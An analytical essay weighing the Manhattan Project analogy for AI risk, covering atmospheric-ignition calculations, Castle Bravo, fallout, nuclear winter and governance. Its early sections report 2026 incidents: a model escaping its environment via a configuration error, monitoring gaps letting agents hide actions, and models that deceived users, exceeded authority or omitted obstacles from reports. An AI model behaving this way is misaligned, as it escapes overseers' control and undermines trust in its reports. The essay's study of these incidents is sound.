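Some things about these systems are predictable. Models have improved fairly regularly as developers trained them with more computing power and data, so a company can roughly forecast how capable its next model will be, but not everything it will do. In METR's measurements, the length of tasks that models can complete has also grown steadily, doubling about every four months.

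Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that this trend carries over to real work. He argues that benchmarks favour tasks whose success a computer can check. According to figures he cites for work inside OpenAI, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's chart implied. He may well be right about everyday work, but a program can often check whether a break-in to a computer system has succeeded, so his argument is less reassuring about incidents like July's.

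Developers also publish much about their models. The system card for GPT-6 Astra covers attempts to bypass its safeguards, factual errors, deception of users and unintended communication between agents. It includes results from outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests, including some from real use.

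Some developers also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI uses that label for a model that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance. Thresholds let a company act on evidence that a model can do something dangerous, even if nobody understands how the model does it. They still depend on accurate evaluations, and OpenAI decides for itself when a model has crossed a threshold.

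### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI slowed down three times in August and September 2026. In August it announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened security and monitoring. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, and had not gone ahead with it as of 26 August.

The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several, and after repairs OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported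 further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also abandoned a release, confirming in late September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had failed safety and alignment tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authority and how it described its work to users. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model behaved more deceptively than the previous version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

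Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. That seems close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be a clear improvement on GPT-6.1, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show whether it is.

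These decisions show that a leading company can pause even while competing with others. They are weaker precedents for waiting until a system is understood. OpenAI used the pauses mainly to contain and monitor its models better, and it withheld GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved in tests. Neither decision required an explanation of why the models behave as they do.

Step 3 of the argument, that companies are deploying AI before anyone understands it, is true to different degrees in late 2026. It is largely true of mechanism, since researchers can explain parts of a model's behaviour but not the whole. It is only partly true of direct effects, because researchers can learn a lot from tests about what models can do, though less about slow effects or about models that detect that they are being tested. It is most clearly true of system effects, where some of the best evidence comes from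 an accident.

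## What did the makers of the atomic bomb know before they used it?

The physicists who designed the atomic bomb understood its mechanism far better than anyone understands how a language model arrives at an answer. A uranium or plutonium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In April 1943 Robert Serber explained the principles in five lectures to new staff at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The United States trusted this theory enough to drop a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without testing one first. The laboratory was less sure of its plutonium bomb, in which explosives had to squeeze a ball of metal evenly from all sides. It tested that design once, at Trinity on 16 July, before the United States used it on Nagasaki on 9 August.

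Before the Trinity test, the physicists did not know how large the explosion would be. They bet on it, and their guesses ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was between 20,000 and 25,000 tons.

The bomb's makers knew much less about its other effects than about its blast and heat. Before the test, they did seriously consider whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because that would have killed everyone.

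### Could the explosion ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942, before Los Alamos existed, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Teller, was already thinking about a second kind of bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts that Enrico Fermi had suggested to him in 1941 that a fission explosion might be hot enough to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release still more energy. At Berkeley, Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each patch of burning air heated the next enough to burn, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

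Hans Bethe, an authority on the reactions that power stars, worked on the problem straight away. Nitrogen nuclei carry strong positive charges and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed. Bethe told the journalist John Horgan in a 1991 interview, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found such fusion "just incredibly unlikely". Meanwhile, Oppenheimer had taken a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. By Bethe's account, Oppenheimer was convinced soon after his return that there was no danger. But Compton wrote in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed further experiments to be sure, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

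Bethe (1946) published a version of the argument for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as the US Navy prepared to test bombs at sea. An atomic bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of the sun was thought to be at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most important reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. The sun keeps burning only because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small volume of hot air or water loses its heat almost at once.

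The full calculation is in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a secret Los Alamos report (LA-602, August 1946) by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It compares how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it. The most energetic of the likely reactions between two nitrogen nuclei produces a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times the energy from a chemical reaction between two molecules. The helium nucleus hits other nuclei and heats them, but the hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy leaves the region that would have to stay hot.

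The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor":

safety factor = energy radiated away per second ÷ energy released by fusion per second

A fusion reaction in the atmosphere's nitrogen dies out if the ratio of energy lost to energy produced is above 1. Physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and that, at high enough energies, nuclei fused whenever they touched. The second assumption put the fusion rate at about sixteen times the highest rates measured when physicists fired neutrons and helium nuclei at nitrogen.

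Even on these assumptions, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. The historian Alex Wellerstein says the physicists found this uncomfortably low given their uncertainties (comment reproduced in Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

The factor of 1.6 is less alarming than it sounds because it applies to air about 100,000 times as hot as Bethe's estimate for the surroundings of a real bomb. Heating too small a volume of air would not ignite the atmosphere, because the energy would escape through its sides. LA-602 considers a ball of air 57 metres in radius. To heat that much air to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split every nucleus in more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The Nagasaki bomb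 contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, X-rays would also collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off more energy, which gave a further margin of safety.

The report still leaves open a "distant" possibility that the atmosphere could burn in a less simple way than the one it analyses. It adds that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The report concludes that expecting the reaction to spread is unreasonable. But it calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis.

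Konopinski, Marvin and Teller finished LA-602 thirteen months after Trinity, so its safety factor isn't evidence of how safe anyone had shown the test to be beforehand. Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote an earlier paper on the subject in 1943, probably with similar reasoning, but most of the public evidence for what the physicists believed before the test comes from what they said afterwards. Bethe told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and that it had never crossed his mind at Trinity. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the question and played down how much concern there had been.

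Others seem to have been a little less certain. Fermi offered bets on whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, which Bethe describes as a joke to relieve tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than he had expected and thought for an instant that it had really happened. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. (He wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to make the comparison come out that way.)

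Later work strengthened the conclusion. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion proved less likely than LA-602 had assumed. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the analysis from first principles, and it got essentially the same result. In 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air whose nuclei fused far more readily than real ones do. A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the explosion. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, called ignition of the air or the sea "completely impossible".

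The physicists were right, and probably for good reasons, since an overlooked reaction would have had to be enormously stronger than any they knew of to change the answer. How they decided is harder to defend. A few people settled the matter in secret, without the measurements that Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary. In March 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman complained to Bethe that, to an outsider, an argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak. He worried less about the end of the world than about what the public would do to science if it learned that scientists had been careless.

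### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. She reported him as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. By her account, he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of igniting the atmosphere proved greater than about three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower.

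Nobody has found a calculation behind the three-in-a-million figure that Buck attributed to Compton. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that LA-602 contains no probability and no results from which one could be derived. It compares energies, which can lead a physicist to conclude that a reaction will not spread, but not that it has a three-in-a-million chance of spreading. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected a story that made him look reckless with the future of humanity. The number itself is also uncertain, because Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

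Whether or not anyone used it in 1945, the limit is useful for seeing what accepting a small chance of a very large disaster amounts to. A standard measure is expected deaths, the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. The world's population in 1945 was about 2.3 billion:

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

By this measure, taking a risk at Compton's limit was as bad as killing about 7,000 people for certain, or about 770 using Horgan's version of the limit. An official who believed that the bomb would save more than 7,000 lives by shortening the war could have accepted either risk.

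The measure counts only people alive at the time, but human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Kent compares such risks with the official limits on exposing the public to radiation. He argues that, even if we give no weight to future generations, being consistent with those limits would mean keeping the chance of a global catastrophe no higher than about one in a million billion per year. Compton's limit is three billion times that. Kent was writing about peacetime physics experiments. People fighting Nazi Germany could reasonably have accepted more danger, though it is hard to see how they could have justified a gap that size.

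Three in a million is also much smaller than the chance that able physicists working quickly have overlooked something. A calculation can therefore support so low a figure only if there is good reason to think that no plausible mistake would change the result. LA-602 tried to provide that reason by using exaggerated assumptions to leave a margin for error. Nine years after Trinity, American weapons designers made a mistake about fusion with no such margin.

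### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, in the Castle Bravo test, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, in a caption added to its republication of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb, puts the expected yield at six megatons and the actual yield at 15, a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Press reports from April 1954, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, put the expected yield at four to six megatons and the actual yield at about 14. The explosion also left scientific instruments unable to record its full effects.

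The designers misjudged the fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. They counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, when a neutron strikes it. Tritium fuses readily with deuterium. Most of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute almost nothing, but the very fast neutrons in a fusion explosion split it too, into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel, which raised the yield and made the fallout (radioactive debris that drifts back to earth) much worse.

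That fallout came down on more than 200 Marshall Islanders, American servicemen at a weather station and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The boat's radio operator died that September. The people of Rongelap Atoll, who had thought the ash was a curiosity, waited about two days for the navy to move them, and many who were children at the time later developed thyroid tumours. Ignorance of how lithium-7 would behave explains only part of this harm. The commanders also went ahead with the test after forecasters had reported, the night before, that the winds were becoming less favourable.

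The Bravo test weakens the claim that the bomb's makers understood its mechanism, at least for later bombs. They knew the principles well enough to build a working weapon, but underestimated its yield by a factor of 2.5 because of one reaction they had not foreseen. Of the nuclear episodes, Bravo best supports the argument from analogy, since missing knowledge directly caused much of the harm. But it was a test, and it took place years after the first deployment.

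### Radiation sickness

The makers of the atomic bomb knew some of the dangers of its radiation before they used it, although its effects at Hiroshima and Nagasaki are often described as a complete surprise. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, the refugee physicists who first showed the British government that a bomb small enough for an aircraft was possible, warned that its radiation could kill people who entered the area days later. They also expected the wind to carry radioactive material to civilians. On 31 May 1945 Oppenheimer told the committee advising President Truman on the bomb that its neutrons would endanger life within at least two-thirds of a mile of the explosion.

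Planners nevertheless gave radiation little weight, because they assumed that blast or heat would kill almost anyone close enough to receive a fatal dose. But thousands of survivors who had seemed unhurt, or had been recovering, lost their hair, bled under the skin and died of infections weeks after the explosion. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, at first took Japanese reports of these deaths for propaganda. In 1946 the US Strategic Bombing Survey attributed roughly 15 to 20% of the deaths to radiation.

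Some effects took much longer to appear. Leukaemia became noticeably more common among survivors within a few years, and other cancers only after a decade or more. Researchers learned this by following the survivors for the rest of their lives, and could not have learned it beforehand from any test in the desert.

The Trinity test spread fallout across eastern New Mexico, and about 20 miles from the explosion instruments recorded levels likely to cause serious illness. The scientists and soldiers in charge knew little about fallout and had monitors in few places, since their priority was a weapon that could end the war. Studies decades later estimated that the fallout probably caused several hundred cancers. Nineteen months after Hiroshima, Reines (1947) examined in a Los Alamos report, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air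 of the whole planet.

People at the top of the project knew of the danger in general terms but underestimated it, and they had strong reasons not to look closely. Much of the ignorance was what the European Environment Agency calls institutional. It was societal only for the slow effects, which nobody had yet had a chance to observe.

### Effects that took decades to find

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Its electromagnetic pulse, a very short and intense burst of radio energy, knocked out some 300 streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, set off burglar alarms and disabled a telephone link. Scientists had known since 1945 that nuclear explosions produce such pulses, and Fermi had the instruments at the Trinity test shielded against one. The pulse from the high-altitude explosion was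 far stronger than they had predicted.

Conrad Longmire, a Los Alamos physicist, worked out why within about two years. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules in the upper atmosphere, and the earth's magnetic field bends the electrons in the same direction at once, so they act like a huge aerial above everything within sight of the explosion. Starfish Prime also left a belt of fast electrons around the earth. These damaged several of the few satellites in orbit at the time, including Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the explosion.

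The last of these discoveries, and potentially the most important, was that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the climate. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires would put vast amounts of smoke into the air. The next year Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a model of the effects in *Science*. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, soot from burning cities and forests blocked so much sunlight that temperatures in the middle of continents fell far below freezing for months. They called this nuclear winter. By then the two superpowers had spent more than thirty years building tens of thousands of warheads and planning for their use, and nobody had seriously studied what the smoke would do to harvests.

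Scientists still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Models from later in the 1980s, which included the oceans and the movement of air, showed milder cooling, and some researchers spoke of a "nuclear autumn" instead. Since 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues have found with modern climate models that sunlight would heat the soot from the fires and lift it into the stratosphere, where it would be above the rain and could stay for years. A 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. But in 2018 a Los Alamos group under Jon Reisner simulated the fires from a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter.

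Much of the disagreement is about how much would burn and how high the smoke would go, which nobody can test at full scale. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, due to report in 2027. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, the effect of the smoke, which could kill more people than the blasts, remains highly uncertain. It is also the clearest nuclear example of a system effect, because one bomb on one city would not cause it.

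Wiescher and Langanke mention a smaller omission in LA-602, which examined whether nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse with one another but not what the bomb's neutrons would do to them. The neutrons turned some of the nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere, and some of what they produced is now in everyone's body.

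### The warnings of June and July 1945

Between 110,000 and 210,000 people died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945, most of them from the blast and heat that the designers intended. Everyone who approved the bomb's use knew it would destroy a city, so the deaths from blast and heat did not result from a failure to understand the technology.

Several scientists also foresaw much of what would follow. In June 1945 seven members of Compton's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a report now known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, because the basic science was no secret and other countries could find uranium. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They also warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for any agreement on international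 control. They proposed instead demonstrating the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island.

The government asked four senior scientists, including Compton, Oppenheimer and Fermi, whether a demonstration could end the war. They answered that they could not think of one likely to do so and, as CERN Courier notes, advised immediate military use. When Compton forwarded the Franck Report, he had objected that it did not mention the lives the bomb might save, a serious argument in the summer of 1945. It is also unclear whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race, since the Soviet Union already had spies at Los Alamos and its own bomb project.

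In July Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, collected the signatures of 70 scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge. Their petition asked Truman not to use the bomb until Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. It stalled in the chain of command and never reached Truman, and the public could not read it in full until 1963. The Chicago scientists and the men who overruled them agreed about what the bomb would do to a city but disagreed about politics and strategy, which further study of the bomb would not have settled.

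## Where does the nuclear comparison fit AI, and where does it break?

AI researchers disagree much more about what their technology will do than the bomb's makers did, mainly because they have no theory that could settle the question.

### A theory to calculate with

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics when it began in 1942. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* pointed out in 2019 that the project needed very little new physics. Its hard problems were in engineering, such as separating the uranium that splits easily from the much more common kind that doesn't. Nobody has an equally strong theory of animal or machine intelligence. The bomb's makers also knew what success would look like, whereas researchers still dispute what would count as human-level AI.

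That essay predates ChatGPT and is partly out of date. It describes AI as a collection of separate projects, but today one general method, training large models on enormous amounts of data, produces most of the systems that worry people. That method is still not a theory of how these systems work.

Manhattan Project physicists had a theory that let them use pessimistic assumptions to calculate a worst case for a bomb igniting the atmosphere. An AI company has no equivalent theory for calculating an upper limit on the harm a model could cause. It has to rely on tests, and the model may behave differently outside them.

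The bomb is a poor example of a technology whose makers didn't understand its mechanism. They understood it well but still failed to foresee the scale of the fallout or the possibility of nuclear winter. This may support a different argument, that people who understand their technology less well will probably miss more. The argument is plausible, but those nuclear surprises came from releasing a huge amount of energy at once, and AI has no equivalent. Developers can also run a model many thousands of times before release, while the physicists tested their plutonium design once before using it. The nuclear case is a reason to expect surprises from AI, but it doesn't help much in predicting how bad they will be.

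### Three in a million and 10 percent

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed. His personal estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

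Compton had reportedly refused to accept more than about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Dividing one number by the other gives:

0.10 ÷ 0.000003 ≈ 33,000

The ratio is uncertain because sources disagree about Compton's limit. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which raises the ratio to 300,000. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call the Compton story apocryphal in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* and put the limit at three in 100,000, which lowers the ratio to about 3,300.

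The two numbers also differ in kind. Compton's was the most risk he would accept, and the physics argument that the real danger was lower didn't produce a probability. When a radiation physicist repeated the three-in-a-million figure in 1975, Bethe replied that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). Hubinger's number is an informed person's judgement, made without a calculation, about many possible chains of events involving several companies and models that nobody has built yet.

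Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of this sort ranging from 10–20%, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton describes all such numbers as gut feeling. Bethe's calculation reportedly persuaded Oppenheimer, but no calculation exists that could settle the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

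In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on companies building superintelligent AI to calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability of losing control of it, according to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

Hubinger's 10% chance that AI kills everyone is a guess, but it can still matter to someone who believes it. American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below one in 10,000 per year, a limit that Engels and colleagues cite. Spread evenly over a decade, Hubinger's 10% is about 1% per year, a hundred times that limit, and a damaged reactor core doesn't kill everyone. In expected deaths, 10% of the world's eight billion people is 800 million, compared with about 7,000 for Compton's limit. Anyone who accepted both Hubinger's estimate and Compton's standard would have to stop building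 AI. The usual defence for continuing is that less careful people would build it anyway, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Five differences

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually start by pointing out that a bomb has one purpose, while AI can be used across most of the economy. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain why this makes AI hard to control. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so inspectors know what to look for. AI has no comparable step that separates dangerous uses from safe ones, because a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

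The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich doubts that the nuclear line was ever so clear. Her paper *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* explains that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were mainly disagreements about where the line lay, and that governments settled it by negotiation. They might negotiate lines for AI too, though without a physical process like enrichment to base them on. AI's many uses also complicate the argument about haste. They give developers far more effects to study, so developers are likelier to miss some, but delay also does more harm because it holds back medical and economic benefits along with the dangers.

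Ownership is another difference. The US government started and ran the bomb project and understood the science, whereas private companies lead in AI, a contrast that Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls crucial. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. Raskin, who co-wrote the "first contact" essay, finds this alarming and asks in a 2026 interview, Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, whether the world would feel safe if eight private companies had raced to make the most powerful bomb.

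State control did not guarantee care, however. A few people settled in secret whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and the commanders of Castle Bravo went ahead after an unfavourable wind forecast. AI companies, by contrast, publish safety documents, and courts can hold them liable. Both technologies also leave some major decisions to very few people. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful models. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* makes this comparison but notes that the harm from a release would come later, through what other people do with the model.

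The pressure to build seems much the same under either kind of ownership. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) went through Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to find out why scientists kept working on something they feared. Some of the scientists' reasons closely resembled those AI developers give now.

Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. Other countries can usually detect reactors, fuel or centrifuges moving across a border. Once a company has published a trained model, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards with a little more training. Even secret nuclear tests leave traces. American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive particles from a covert Soviet explosion, while a rival's progress in AI is much harder to gauge, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

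But scarce materials explain only part of why so few countries have the bomb. In 1949 a US intelligence report predicted a Soviet bomb by mid-1953 and gave 1950 as the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* concludes that the technical obstacles were weaker than people had thought, yet the spread of nuclear weapons still tapered off. Something else must have held countries back, which offers some hope for restraint over AI. Easy copying is still a reason for more care before a model's release, because governments can't find and delete every copy the way they can dismantle warheads. That removes the chance to correct a mistake afterwards, which Collingridge thought so important.

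After August 1945 nobody could doubt that the bomb was dangerous. AI has not caused mass deaths, and experts disagree about whether it could. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, dismisses the idea that AI threatens human existence as nonsense. He thinks people learned to imagine such catastrophes from nuclear war, and he lists predictions of famine and overpopulation that failed. These failures are a good reason to be suspicious of doomsayers in general, but they are not evidence about any particular AI system.

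The incidents of 2026 may not end the dispute, according to a Foreign Affairs analysis summarised in Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*. The analysis argues that because the incidents did no large-scale damage and happened far from most people's lives, they are unlikely to create lasting political pressure by themselves.

Röhrlich thinks the usual story about Hiroshima is too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading, and the IAEA did not exist until 1957. Raskin points to *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. He credits it with helping to make later arms talks possible, and he takes this as evidence that people can act on a disaster before it happens. But its viewers already knew from Hiroshima that the weapon worked, while many people doubt that AI poses a comparable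 danger.

Governments will find it harder to agree without shared proof of AI's danger, but the danger may be just as great. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges them not to wait for another warning shot. Proof may also never come from a single event. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than a sudden nuclear attack. If that is right, the harm could build up from many uses at once, which would fit Harari's view that AI has no single danger scenario.

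Finally, AI can help people build better AI. "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI," says Raskin, who expects that the first company to automate AI research could gain a runaway lead. Nuclear weapons did contribute a little to their successors, since a fission explosion sets off a hydrogen bomb and designers learned from each test, but people still had to do the designing. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this difference already matters.

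Of the five differences, this one strengthens the warning most. Unlike a warhead, which stays the same while physicists study it, a model may help build its replacement before researchers have understood it. This feedback could also make an arms race harder to stop. The superpowers began to limit their weapons once each could destroy the other and neither could win a nuclear war. If AI companies or governments believe that a small lead will keep growing, they have less reason to accept parity with their rivals.

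### What scholars use the comparison for

The 43 works in Hatz's review fall into four problem areas. Some examine how a transformative technology first develops and how governments first try to control it. Others cover international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, or safety regulation within a country.

Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. Researchers can borrow concepts from it. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined theories of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The comparison also offers warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord, citing Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, argues that secrecy would not give a leading AI project much time for last-minute safety work.

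The comparison's third use is to widen the range of policies people will consider. In the years after 1945, statesmen seriously discussed giving an international organisation control of the bomb, so similar proposals for AI are harder to dismiss as naive.

Klyman and Piliero list many similarities between AI and nuclear weapons, including catastrophic risk and the danger of miscalculation, but consider the differences more important. Because governments can't stop AI from spreading, Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what countries do with it. The precedents they would follow include a US–Soviet agreement on how warships behave near each other and a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks.

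They disagree with Hatz less than it might seem. She defends nuclear policy as a source of ideas, and although they mostly reject it as a template, they borrow some ideas from it. According to their article, the United States shared with the Soviet Union a technology for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. Rival countries might share AI safety technology in the same way.

Hatz's defence doesn't work for steps 1 to 4 of the argument from analogy, because they predict serious harm and so need similar causes to be at work in both cases. Amar Bhidé, who writes about innovation, argues in *The boring truth about AI* (2024) that the causes are quite different. Technologies such as steam engines and antibiotics develop slowly, as many people find and solve unexpected problems while courts and regulators adapt. Bhidé considers the Manhattan Project an exception because it had an urgent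 military purpose. AI has followed the usual pattern for more than seventy years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion four decades after an IBM researcher first wrote a chess program, and IBM later sold its Watson health business for a fraction of what it had invested.

Bhidé's evidence about language models is out of date. He tried ChatGPT in December 2022 for help with a book and found that checking its made-up answers took too much time, but models have improved greatly since. His broader point has held up better, since even the best models fell short in Epoch AI's trial of real work. But gradual adaptation depends on people seeing mistakes and correcting them, which works for a faulty product and might work for most of AI's harms, but would not work for a catastrophe that left nobody able to learn from it.

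### Treaties, inspectors and chips

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Countries would have surrendered their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation, which would also have controlled the raw materials. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to another, Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty also contributed to the plan's failure.

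Many people at the time thought that failure would be fatal. Days after Hiroshima, the editor of The Nation wrote that without a powerful world authority over the bomb, humanity's end was only a matter of time (*This AI Panic Is Nothing New*, The Nation). No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, so she may have been too pessimistic. But there have been close calls, and survival so far doesn't prove the risk was small.

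The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons did better than the Baruch Plan. In the account Hatz reports, the superpowers could agree on it only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. China would probably see a plan that preserved an American lead in AI much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

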